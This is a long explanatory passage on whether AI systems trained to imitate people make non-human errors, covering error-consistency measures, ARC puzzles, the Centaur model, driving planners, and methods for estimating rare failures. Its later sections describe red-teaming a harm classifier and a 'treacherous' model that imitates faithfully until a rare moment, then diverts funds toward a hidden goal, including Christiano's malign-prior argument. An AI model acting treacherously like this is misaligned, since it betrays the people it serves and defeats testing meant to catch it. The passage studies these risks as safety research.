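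$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of items that both solvers got right or both got wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance. If 12 of the clerk's 20 mistakes are on e-mails that the imitator also got wrong, both are right on 72 e-mails. They therefore agree on 84, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.5.

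| Mistakes on the same e-mails | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 of 20 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 of 20 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains what κ means when the imitator and the clerk are equally accurate. A κ of 0.5 is what we would expect if the imitator copied the clerk's result on half of the e-mails and was right or wrong independently on the rest. Even a perfect imitator would score below 1, because people's mistakes vary. It would score about as high as a second clerk with the same habits, so the κ between people is the right benchmark.

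The score is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. Suppose that, of 100 e-mails, the clerk gets 80 right and the imitator 95, and the clerk also gets all five of the imitator's failures wrong. Error consistency is then only 0.35 because the imitator avoids 15 of the clerk's mistakes, even though avoiding a human mistake is not a non-human error.

Error consistency also does not account for what the wrong answer was. If the clerk answers an e-mail about shipping with last year's rate and the imitator answers it with "I love you", the e-mail counts as agreement. Neither a high score nor a low one therefore shows whether the imitator's errors fall inside the human range.

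Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used the measure on image classifiers. In one test, ten people and several networks labeled 1,280 pictures in which the surface texture of one object covered the shape of another. Error consistency was 0.331 between people but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modeled on the primate visual system.

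In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 52 networks, 90 people and 17 sets of distorted or stylized images. The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy, at least when people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, but they still got different images wrong than people did. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on five of the sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other 12.

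Klein and colleagues reanalyzed these data and again found a gap between people and networks, but most of the differences between individual networks were too small to be reliable. They recommend at least 1,000 trials for each solver. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies with people of 0.15 to 0.45 on a newer set of images, and still calls the differences quite large.

### Wrong answers to abstract puzzles

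To compare the wrong answers themselves, researchers need a task in which people and models can be wrong in many ways. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is one such task. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow a hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, drawing the answer cell by cell.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied the wrong grids drawn by people and by reasoning models. The human answers came from a collection with over 1,700 participants, and the model answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Accuracy across these four model configurations ranged from 25% to 81%, and people's first attempts were right about 60% of the time.

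For each puzzle, the researchers started from a short program that carries out the correct rule. They gave a language model this program and one wrong grid, and asked it to change a few lines so the program would draw that grid. They ran each edited program and kept it only if it drew the grid. After setting aside slips such as one or two miscolored cells, they could reproduce 49% of people's wrong attempts and 51% to 63% of the models', depending on the configuration.

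One puzzle asks the solver to color every shape blue except the odd one out, which should be red. The most common wrong answer came from coloring the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Choosing the wrong feature in this way was the most common kind of error for people (45% of the reproduced errors) and for every model configuration (43% to 64%).

People and models also both oversimplified. The programs for people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct programs. Part of that difference comes from the editing method, which can shorten a program but not lengthen it. When the researchers applied the same method to correct answers, the programs became only 5% shorter. The programs for the models' errors were 12% to 29% shorter than controls of this kind, and the least accurate configuration simplified the most.

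The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by which operations the edits had added or removed. Given a human error and a machine error from the same puzzle, the classifiers would rank them correctly 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two configurations that were more accurate than people, the figure was 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than guessing. The clues were weak; for instance, edits that inserted arithmetic appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of machine errors, depending on the configuration.

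These results cover only errors close to the correct rule. The method would probably have excluded a bizarre grid unrelated to the puzzle before the comparison, and such grids are the most likely to be non-human errors. But it also excluded half of people's wrong attempts, so an answer it could not reproduce isn't necessarily non-human. A machine answer that no participant gave isn't necessarily non-human either, because the analysis had only about ten wrong human attempts per puzzle.

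Puzzle difficulty also differed between people and models. The rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. A model can therefore make a human-looking mistake on a puzzle that people find easy, and if hardly anyone would make that mistake there, it is a non-human error.

### Everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found a closer match in problems about ordinary events. They gave 142 people and 46 language models (42 with open weights) short scenarios with a missing word and two options for filling it. In one, the coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Most people (79%) correctly said the coffee would get colder. When the scenario mentioned stew instead, fewer than 1% said it would get colder, perhaps because they pictured a pot on the stove.

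People were right 71% of the time overall. The model that matched them best, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its preference for the correct answer had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. The match was weaker for single words, with a correlation of 0.40 in a set of scenarios that differed only in details such as coffee or stew.

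Later in the session, a second group of 70 people again saw some of the problems they had got wrong, and they tended to make the same mistake, so people's errors were not just lapses of attention. The strongest models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which got 90% correct, resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the cause inside the models by switching off individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. Switching off heads that responded to particular objects, such as a painting or a mountain, reduced the match with people more than switching off heads that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of". They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching. The experiment supports this directly only for models, because researchers can't switch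 off parts of a participant's brain in the same way.

The two-option format limits what the study can show about non-human errors. Each problem has only one wrong answer, and usually some people choose it. Models couldn't write their own answers, so the study couldn't detect errors such as saying that the coffee turns into a hippopotamus.

### Failures that people do not expect

Schneier and Sanders are mainly concerned with how to catch mistakes. They contrast human errors, which occur at the edge of a person's knowledge, with machine errors, which could turn up anywhere. Casinos rotate their dealers because people slip when they repeat a task too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments after an operation. Such checks work because people know roughly when and where other people go wrong. For example, a person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong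 too. If a model's errors are spread evenly over everything it knows, one error gives little warning of the next.

The puzzle study counts against the strong version of this claim, that models fail at random, because different models often fail on the same puzzles. Their errors cluster, but in places that people would not predict from their own difficulties. The other half of the contrast, that models don't show when a question is beyond them, fits the confidently invented birthdays that Kalai and colleagues collected.

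*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) gives a related example of uneven ability. The researchers asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practicing three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and its movable pieces, but often set up impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn to move although Black was already in check. A novice programmer might have struggled with the movable pieces, but would have checked that the page could be used to practice endgames. The researchers call this kind of failure alien, and expect that newer models may no longer fail at this task.

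They also compared how success falls off as tasks get longer. If a solver has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, the tasks it completes 80% of the time are about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln(1/0.5)} \approx 0.32$$

Models since GPT-4 have had a ratio of about 0.2, and people about 0.04. A lower ratio means success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer. If the curves follow the Weibull distribution, a standard model of failure over time, we can estimate success rates on tasks ten times as long as those a solver completes half the time. The rate would be 3% for current models and 21% for people, compared with 0.1% for a solver with a constant risk of failure.

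Mineault and colleagues attribute people's advantage to noticing and correcting their own errors. They think models lack this skill because text records what people did but rarely how they kept track of their work. Differences between people could also explain part of the gap. If some participants can do a kind of task at almost any length and others can't do it at all, their combined success rate will fall slowly as tasks get longer, even if nobody corrects their errors.

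### A model trained to reproduce human choices

The models in these comparisons learned from general text or images, and most had further training to give correct answers. Centaur is closer to the imitator the theory describes. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Only the words that recorded a participant's choice counted toward the loss.

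On participants held out of training, Centaur's log loss averaged 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialized psychological models. A model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64% would have a loss of 0.44. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did in experiments unlike those in its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, and another tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of training.

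In all these tests, Centaur predicted only the person's next choice, given what they had done so far. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur when it had to continue from its own choices. One task has two slot machines, which pay out 80% and 20% of the time and swap odds after 50 rounds. A crude model that usually repeats the last choice can predict a player well, since players rarely switch. But when that model plays the game itself, it cannot react to the swap.

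Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played the task itself, it reacted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama adapted more naturally. The models were predicting the choices of a simulated learner, not a person, so the result is only indirect evidence about human behavior.

Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with people on two other tasks. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not reproduce this effect. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur kept using outdated rules and abandoned correct ones more often than people do. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the exploration task for itself and reported that it explored about as much as people. They compared estimates of how strongly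 players sought information, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often players chose the better option, so Centaur may match people on one measure but not the other.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed Centaur's instructions and argue that it has a fundamental difficulty understanding them. If so, it could match people's choices in a familiar experiment and still ignore an instruction that any participant would follow. *Science* (2025) reported that critics also found Centaur could recall far more digits than people can, which is a failure to imitate people even though it is not a mistake.

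In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's tasks, without training them on people's choices. These models fitted the human data about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A close match in behavior therefore does not establish that a model reaches its choices as people do.

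Centaur can still be useful where only typical behavior matters, because a theory about what most people do can hold even if some simulated participants behave in ways no person would. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of human choice from fifty experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that such theories can carry over to them.

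### From common errors to rare ones

Suppose the clerk's imitator gets 5% of its e-mails wrong. The company shows 1,000 of these errors to experienced clerks, who recognize every one as a mistake clerks also make. By the 3/*n* rule for clean tests, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the imitator's errors are non-human, or fewer than 0.015% of its e-mails. At 50,000 e-mails a year, that still allows up to seven non-human errors. The likeness of the other errors to clerks' mistakes has not lowered this limit, because the company had to check about 20,000 e-mails to find 1,000 errors, and any test of 20,000 e-mails without a non-human error gives the same 0.015%.

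A model trained to imitate a clerk will, if it is accurate, copy the clerk's frequent mistakes along with everything else. This explains much of the likeness between their mistakes more simply than assuming that they go wrong for the same reasons. In a rare situation, the model has few or no examples to copy. A model that is human-like everywhere and one that is human-like only where it has plenty of data would both make the clerk's common mistakes. Sharing those mistakes could therefore be a reason to expect fewer non-human errors in rare situations only with a further assumption, such as that the model and the clerk go wrong for the same reasons.

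Some of the evidence is harder to explain as copying. The training text probably contains few records of people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles, so when models oversimplify in the same way as people, they may share a preference for simple rules. That preference could extend to new situations. But even a model whose usual mistakes are entirely human-like can make errors with other causes, such as a token it hardly saw in training or a fact it was never given.

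Differences in common errors are more informative. If an imitator has thousands of examples of routine mail to learn from and still makes mistakes with it that no clerk would make, there is little reason to trust it with kinds of messages it has hardly seen.

The company could also group its test e-mails by how often similar messages appear in the training mail, and have clerks judge the imitator's errors in each group. If clerks recognize 99% of the errors in routine mail as the kind they make, but only 80% of those in unusual mail, then the imitator's errors are less like the clerks' where it had fewer examples. The company would then have reason to expect an even lower percentage in messages too rare to test.

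## Do errors gather in rare, high-stakes situations?

A rare kind of message can also be dangerous. Suppose one e-mail in a million asks the clerk to move the company's savings to a new bank account. At 50,000 e-mails a year, such a message arrives about once in 20 years, so the mail the imitator learned from probably contains none. The imitator could mishandle such a message without visibly raising its average loss.

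### How an average hides a rare situation

Let *w* be the fraction of the demonstrator's decisions that fall in one kind of situation. The average excess loss ε combines the excess loss in that situation with the excess loss everywhere else:

$$\varepsilon = w\,\varepsilon_{\text{rare}} + (1-w)\,\varepsilon_{\text{rest}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon_{\text{rare}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

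The inequality holds because excess loss is never negative. Substituting ε/*w* into the ceiling for a single decision gives 1 − exp(−ε/*w*), the largest possible share of non-human decisions in the rare situation given an average excess loss of ε. The table uses ε = 0.001 nats.

| Share of decisions | Excess loss allowed there | Ceiling on non-human decisions there |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.001 nats | 0.1% |
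| 1 in 100 | 0.1 nats | 9.5% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3.3 nats | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 nats | practically 100% |

An allowance of 1,000 nats does not constrain the imitator. It could give the clerk's way of handling a message a probability of only 1% in more than 200 kinds of message that rare before its average excess loss reached 0.001 nats. That average would have to fall to about 0.00000001 nats to bring the ceiling in the last row down to 1%.

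Driving gives a realistic value for *w*. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6.4 million miles of logs at the robotaxi company Waymo for unusual situations, such as animals or furniture on the road. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found, leaving 0.03% of the driving, the value in the third row of the table. Much of the rest is uneventful. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Zöllner, 2026) reports that in another Waymo dataset, the recording car never moves in 20% of the clips, and 30% begin with no other road user within 10 meters.

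### Why errors might gather there

The arithmetic shows only that errors could still gather in rare situations when the average is low. One reason to expect them there is that the imitator has few examples to learn from. People also become more careful when something could go badly wrong, so ordinary examples can mislead the imitator about what a person would do. The clerk answers most e-mails within a minute, relying on what the message says, but would phone the manager before moving the savings. An imitator that generalizes from the ordinary e-mails will reply without phoning.

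Careful people also stay out of trouble, so their data has few examples of how to escape it. The training data for *ChauffeurNet*, a 2018 Waymo study of imitation, contained no real collisions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a planner (the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path) trained by imitation. It never learned to slow down to avoid a collision, because its training data contained too few of the dangerous moments before a stop. Its average speed when it hit something was 5.27 meters per second, compared with 1.95 for a version that had learned in simulation among copies of itself.

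The loss also doesn't depend on the stakes, so steering 20 centimeters too far right adds the same amount to the loss beside an empty field as beside a cyclist.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) is an economist's model of uneven reliability. It compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters long, and the long spans are the weak ones. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way on long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 meters over the crossing. Users therefore meet a model's weaknesses more often than a count of its gaps suggests. But the gaps in Gans's model fall at random, so they are no more likely where mistakes are dangerous. Any such tendency would have to come from the scarcity of examples and from people's caution.

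### Does a catastrophe require competence?

Most random errors are harmless, and a large catastrophe usually takes many coordinated steps. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that AI systems "cannot randomly stumble into" catastrophic actions because such actions are too complex.

Suppose an imitator makes a non-human error in one decision out of 1,000, and one in 100 of those errors advances a particular disaster. Each decision then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of advancing the disaster. If the disaster requires ten such errors in a row and the errors are independent, the chance that any given ten decisions cause it is 1 in 10⁵⁰. If it requires only one, an imitator that makes five decisions a second will cause it about once every five and a half hours.

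A car can kill someone with one wrong turn of the wheel. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive similarly says that physical AI has no button to reload or refresh after a mistake. The number of steps needed to cause serious harm also depends on the controls that people give the system. Emptying the company's account would take a long fraud if the imitator could only write e-mails, but a single command if it could make payments.

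The calculation for long plans also assumes that the errors are independent, but they may share a cause. People often carry out long plans, including harmful ones, and write about them at length. Suppose a language model misreads a business request as the opening of a crime novel and continues in the character of the thief. The misreading is one error, but the model can then carry out the later steps as competently as the thieves in its training text. The chance of the whole sequence is then close to the chance of the misreading.

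The need for competence therefore supports Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about human extinction more than it supports any claim that a car or a payment system is safe. Taking control of humanity would require many steps, and people would have time to notice some of them. Even for extinction, the argument covers only accidents, not errors that a system times on purpose.

### Evidence from driving

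Researchers use two kinds of test for AI planners that imitate human drivers. An open-loop test compares the planner's proposed path with the path a person took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car and has to respond to the situations its own driving creates.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner on about 60 days of expert driving, split into about 30 million examples. The planner handled simple tasks well, such as stopping at red lights and following a lane. But when a parked car partly blocked the road, the planner hit the car in about half of 20 trials and sometimes got stuck behind it. When the researchers started the planner off-center and at an angle on the approach to a curve, it failed to recover in all 20 trials.

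They then added artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its path, along with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. They also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples. The resulting planner hit the parked car in only 10% of trials, in some of which the car started too fast for any driver to avoid a collision. It recovered in all the off-center trials. In the open-loop test, however, the pure imitator's paths were closer to the human ones.

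Each of those tests had only 20 trials, and the researchers chose the situations. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, measured failures at Waymo across levels of difficulty. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model rated each segment by how likely another planner was to have a collision or near miss there. A failure was any collision or departure from the road. These are the failure rates of four planners that trained on the full range of difficulty:

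| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 9.7% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 7.3% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Reward only | 5.3% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Cloning plus reward | 3.7% | 2.9% | 3.4% |

The cloned planner failed about once every four minutes overall, far more often than a competent human driver. Both imitators failed more than twice as often in the hardest segments as overall. This pattern did not appear in the planner trained only on a reward that penalized getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. That suggests imitation, and not just the difficulty of the segments, causes failures to concentrate there.

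The cloned planner's failures are modestly concentrated in the hardest segments. If these rates hold for driving in general, the hardest 1% of segments account for only about 2% of its failures. Difficulty is also an imperfect measure of rarity, and a situation that makes up 1% of driving is still common compared with one in a million. These results don't show how much worse the cloned planner would do in situations that rare.

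The mix of training examples caused part of the problem. When the cloned planner trained only on the hardest 10% of segments, its failure rate in the hardest 1% dropped from 9.7% to 5.8%, although it had far fewer examples. Training only on the hardest 1% left it with too few examples, and its failure rate on those segments was 7.7%.

Adding reward to that training on the hardest 10% lowered the rate further, to 2.6%, but the planner covered only 88% of the distance the human drivers did, compared with 98% for the cloned planner. The simulator also caused some of the failures. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so they sometimes hit the planner's car when it was no longer where the human driver had been. These collisions accounted for 15 of the 40 failures that the researchers examined for the planner trained with reward, compared with 6 of 40 for the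 imitator that practiced in simulation.

Later studies also find that how closely a planner matches human paths is a poor guide to its safety in hard situations. In *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025), the best cloned planner had very low error when predicting one step ahead, but consistently failed in challenging simulations. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that training a planner longer on recordings gave it the lowest open-loop error in its family, but also added the most at-fault failures.

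One reason for the mismatch, according to Xu and colleagues, is that an unusual situation may allow several sensible responses, but the recording shows only one. A planner that drives partly off the road to avoid an obstacle may be right even if the human driver braked. The researchers therefore asked experts to rate three possible paths at critical moments on a scale from 0 to 10, and scored planners by how well their paths matched the ones the experts preferred.

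*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) provides opposing evidence. Within one series of models, those with lower open-loop error also had fewer closed-loop failures, so the paper proposes open-loop error as a good proxy for them. It notes that studies that found no connection had compared different kinds of model. With Cowling's robot arm, too, the connection held within one kind of imitator but not across kinds. But the total number of failures can fall even if performance in the rarest situations does not improve.

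Several teams have tried to fix the shortage by generating dangerous scenes for planners to train on. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), training on these scenes cut the SparseDrive planner's collision rate in a simulated crash test from 52.7% to 28.2%, although its open-loop error rose. Another planner, UniAD, improved greatly in the open-loop test, but its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

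Scenes aimed at a planner's weaknesses seem to reduce its collisions more than generic scenes, which aren't designed for any particular planner. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% with targeted scenes and to 19.1% with generic ones. For another planner, DiffusionDrive, targeted scenes cut the rate from 37.5% to 19.2%, while generic ones did not help. SparseDrive's collision rate in ordinary driving stayed the same, so a test on ordinary driving would have missed the improvement.

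The gains are sometimes small. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested a planner on scenarios chosen because it had failed or nearly failed in them. Additional training on generated scenarios lowered its failure rate only from 36.8% to 34.0%.

Robotaxis on public roads offer another, less direct test. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. They had 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on the type of crash, than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

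Waymo's cars still fail in some unusual situations. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they kept passing stopped school buses after a software update and a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, which involved closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Some human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so that error isn't necessarily non-human.

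Waymo's cars also rely on more than imitation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists reinforcement learning, closed-loop simulation, an AI critic that looks for bad driving, and a separate safety system that checks every planned path. The cars drive millions of miles a week, so they encounter once-in-a-million-mile events every week. For rarer events, the company has built a simulator that can generate scenes such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, which Waymo (2026) describes as almost impossible to record in large numbers.

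### Training on failures before they happen

Learning by trial and error does not work when even one error is unacceptable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. A system can still learn from catastrophes in simulations or written descriptions, if someone can recognize them as catastrophes.

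Adversarial training starts with a search for a plausible situation in which the system would do something catastrophic. A judge confirms the failure, the system trains on it with a penalty, and the search begins again. If the search covered every possible situation and the system learned from each failure, the system would eventually never fail catastrophically. The judge would not have to watch it in use, when there may be no time to check each action. But there are far too many possible situations to search them all, so people or another AI system search only some of them.

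In 2022, the AI safety organization Redwood Research tried this on a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, in a project Paul Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, describes the setup. A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. An injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe.

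The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled examples from fan fiction. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that it would miss, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. As the collection of these examples grew, the researchers trained new versions of the classifier on it.

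By the end, contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The remaining failures were usually milder. The original classifier had missed a character losing a hand, while the worst miss in a small sample from the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they could still find blatant injuries that the final classifier missed.

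None of this progress showed up in a test on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. By the 3/*n* rule, even a test of that size with no misses could not have ruled out a rate of about 30 misses per million examples.

The low miss rate came partly from a strict threshold. The classifier also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations, which barely mattered because the language model could write another continuation. A driving system cannot discard a quarter of its safe options as easily when it has to act at once.

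### Estimating failures nobody has observed

Random testing needs many clean runs to rule out a rare failure, so *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used importance sampling. It tested dangerous situations more often than they occur, then corrected for the oversampling.

Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be the situation in test *i*, and let *c*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate over *n* tests is

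$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f_{\text{use}}(x_i)}{f_{\text{test}}(x_i)}\,c_i$$

where *f*<sub>use</sub> is how often the situation occurs in real use and *f*<sub>test</sub> is how often it occurs in the test.

Suppose one e-mail in 10,000 asks for an unusual payment. A random test of 10,000 e-mails would contain about one such request and probably reveal nothing. If the company instead makes half of its 10,000 test e-mails payment requests, it must count each failure on them as 1/5,000 of a failure. If the imitator fails on 25 of the 5,000 requests and on nothing else, its estimated failure rate is one in 2 million e-mails.

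The company has to know which situations to test more often. Uesato and colleagues used data from earlier versions of the same system, which failed more frequently, to train a second network to predict from the starting conditions whether a run would fail. They then used its predictions to choose the tests. The systems they tested had learned from reward rather than imitation, but the method requires only a record of when earlier versions failed.

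One system controlled a simulated human body that had to stay standing. A typical trained version fell once in 110,000 runs, so random testing would need about that many runs to find a fall, while the guided search needed 33. In a driving simulator, the guided search cut the typical number of runs needed to find a failure from 1,000 to 5. It helped less with estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, which took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 for the body and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car.

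The method relies on the final system failing in ways similar to how its earlier versions failed. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor will steer the tests away from the new failures. The estimate can then be much too low.

For a language model, the company can also calculate the probability of a particular reply without waiting for the model to send it. Suppose the highest probability of a reply agreeing to move the savings is 1 in 10 million among 100 test e-mails, 1 in a million among 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, the highest probability among 10 million e-mails will be about 1 in 100. This forecast depends on the highest probability rising gradually as the company looks at more e-mails. It would miss an isolated failure, such as one caused by a string of gibberish that stops working when a single token changes.

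The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the risk without finding any bad inputs. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is too small for any test to measure.

One version of the method starts with a bell-shaped distribution over possible inputs and calculates approximately how each layer of the network changes it. The last layer is a detector that labels the outcome as catastrophic or not, so the result is an estimated probability of catastrophe. But the approximation at each layer fits typical behavior best, and may leave out a feature that matters only in a catastrophe. Also, nobody yet knows how to build a reliable detector.

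The assumption that the 20 features switch on independently is as doubtful as the same assumption about the steps of a long plan. If a misreading that happens once in a million inputs switches them all on together, the true risk is at least one in a million. In the center's experiments up to that point, its methods had not done better than importance sampling.

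## Could an imitator be accurate until the moment that matters?

In the worst case, an imitator's errors come from a goal inside the model. Suppose the company's imitator copies the clerk perfectly until it gets the rare request to move the savings, and then sends the money to a stranger. Until that request, its loss is the same as a faithful copy's, however many old e-mails the company tests it on. Its loss on the request itself is enormous, but the company can see this only after the money is gone.

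AI safety researchers call a model treacherous if it predicts people accurately until an error would serve some goal, and then makes that error.

### Equal loss, unequal weight

If the records cannot distinguish two models, the choice between them depends on which one the learner favored before it had any records. Let F be the faithful model, T the treacherous one and D the records. Bayes' rule gives

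$$\frac{P(T\mid D)}{P(F\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid T)}{P(D\mid F)}\cdot\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}$$

Both models give the records the same probability, so the first factor on the right is 1, and the odds stay equal to the ratio of the prior weights, which the learner assigned at the start. Suppose only these two models remain and the learner averages their predictions. The chance of a theft when the message arrives is then about 0.1% if the treacherous model has a thousandth of the faithful model's weight, and 99.9% if it has a thousand times that weight.

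Theorists usually give more weight to simpler models. Under the universal prior, an idealized scheme that covers every possible computer program, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. A treacherous model that is 10 bits shorter than the faithful one therefore starts with about 1,000 times as much weight.

If the faithful model is 1,000 bits long, such a learner's expected excess loss, added up over all its predictions, is at most 1,000 bits (693 nats). A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* appealed to a guarantee of this kind, and another replied that a model with a goal can delay a false prediction indefinitely. The guarantee is correct, but it does not exclude a catastrophe. An error by a treacherous model that holds 99.9% of the weight adds about 10 bits of loss, so about 100 such errors fit within the limit.

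### Agents inside a hypothesis

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may favor treacherous models. The argument begins with very short programs that describe universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few simple rules can produce complex patterns. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes. They might suspect that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions, and that their own universe is one of the hypotheses under consideration.

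The beings could then try to influence those decisions. Somewhere in their universe, they would produce a sequence of data that matched what the predictor had already received, such as a record of human behavior on Earth. They could not know what the predictor had received, so they would choose at random among the data that important decision makers might be using. If they guessed right, their universe would be a hypothesis that had predicted people perfectly so far. At an important moment, they would continue the sequence with something that served their interests but that no person would do.

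This explanation of a clerk's e-mails seems very roundabout, but the direct one is long too, because it has to specify the laws of physics and then the exact place in the universe where the data originates. Most places, such as the inside of a star, are useless to the beings because nobody makes decisions there. By concentrating on decision makers, the beings save some of the bits needed to specify the place. The argument is that this saving could offset the bits needed to describe their own universe, which may need only a few simple laws.

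Cohen and Hutter reply that another explanation is shorter still. If it helps to assume that the data comes from an important decision maker, a program can contain that assumption directly, without any beings. Such a program would have the same advantage but would contain nothing that has a reason to depart from human behavior. They add that the beings would still have to pick the right place within the right world, and that if the beings were the simplest explanation, people should believe that their own observations come from such beings too.

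The dispute is about whether writing the assumption out takes fewer bits than getting it as a by-product of evolution in a simple universe. Cohen objected in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) that the beings cannot find out which part of their universe the predictor reads as data. They would have to guess, and sensible beings would rarely think the attempt worthwhile. Christiano replied in the comments that beings who made the attempt with a probability of only 1% would lose just 7 bits. He added that they could send the data in many ways at once, for example through extremely energetic events or star-sized patterns of matter. He thinks a simple rule for reading data from a universe is more likely to pick up one of these signals than the output of one particular camera.

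*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so the beings could not use it or simulate anyone who did, and would have to work with approximations. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former skeptic who no longer finds an obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the attack would fail in practice. It lists many conditions that the beings' universe would have to meet, such as having enough computing power for huge numbers of simulations.

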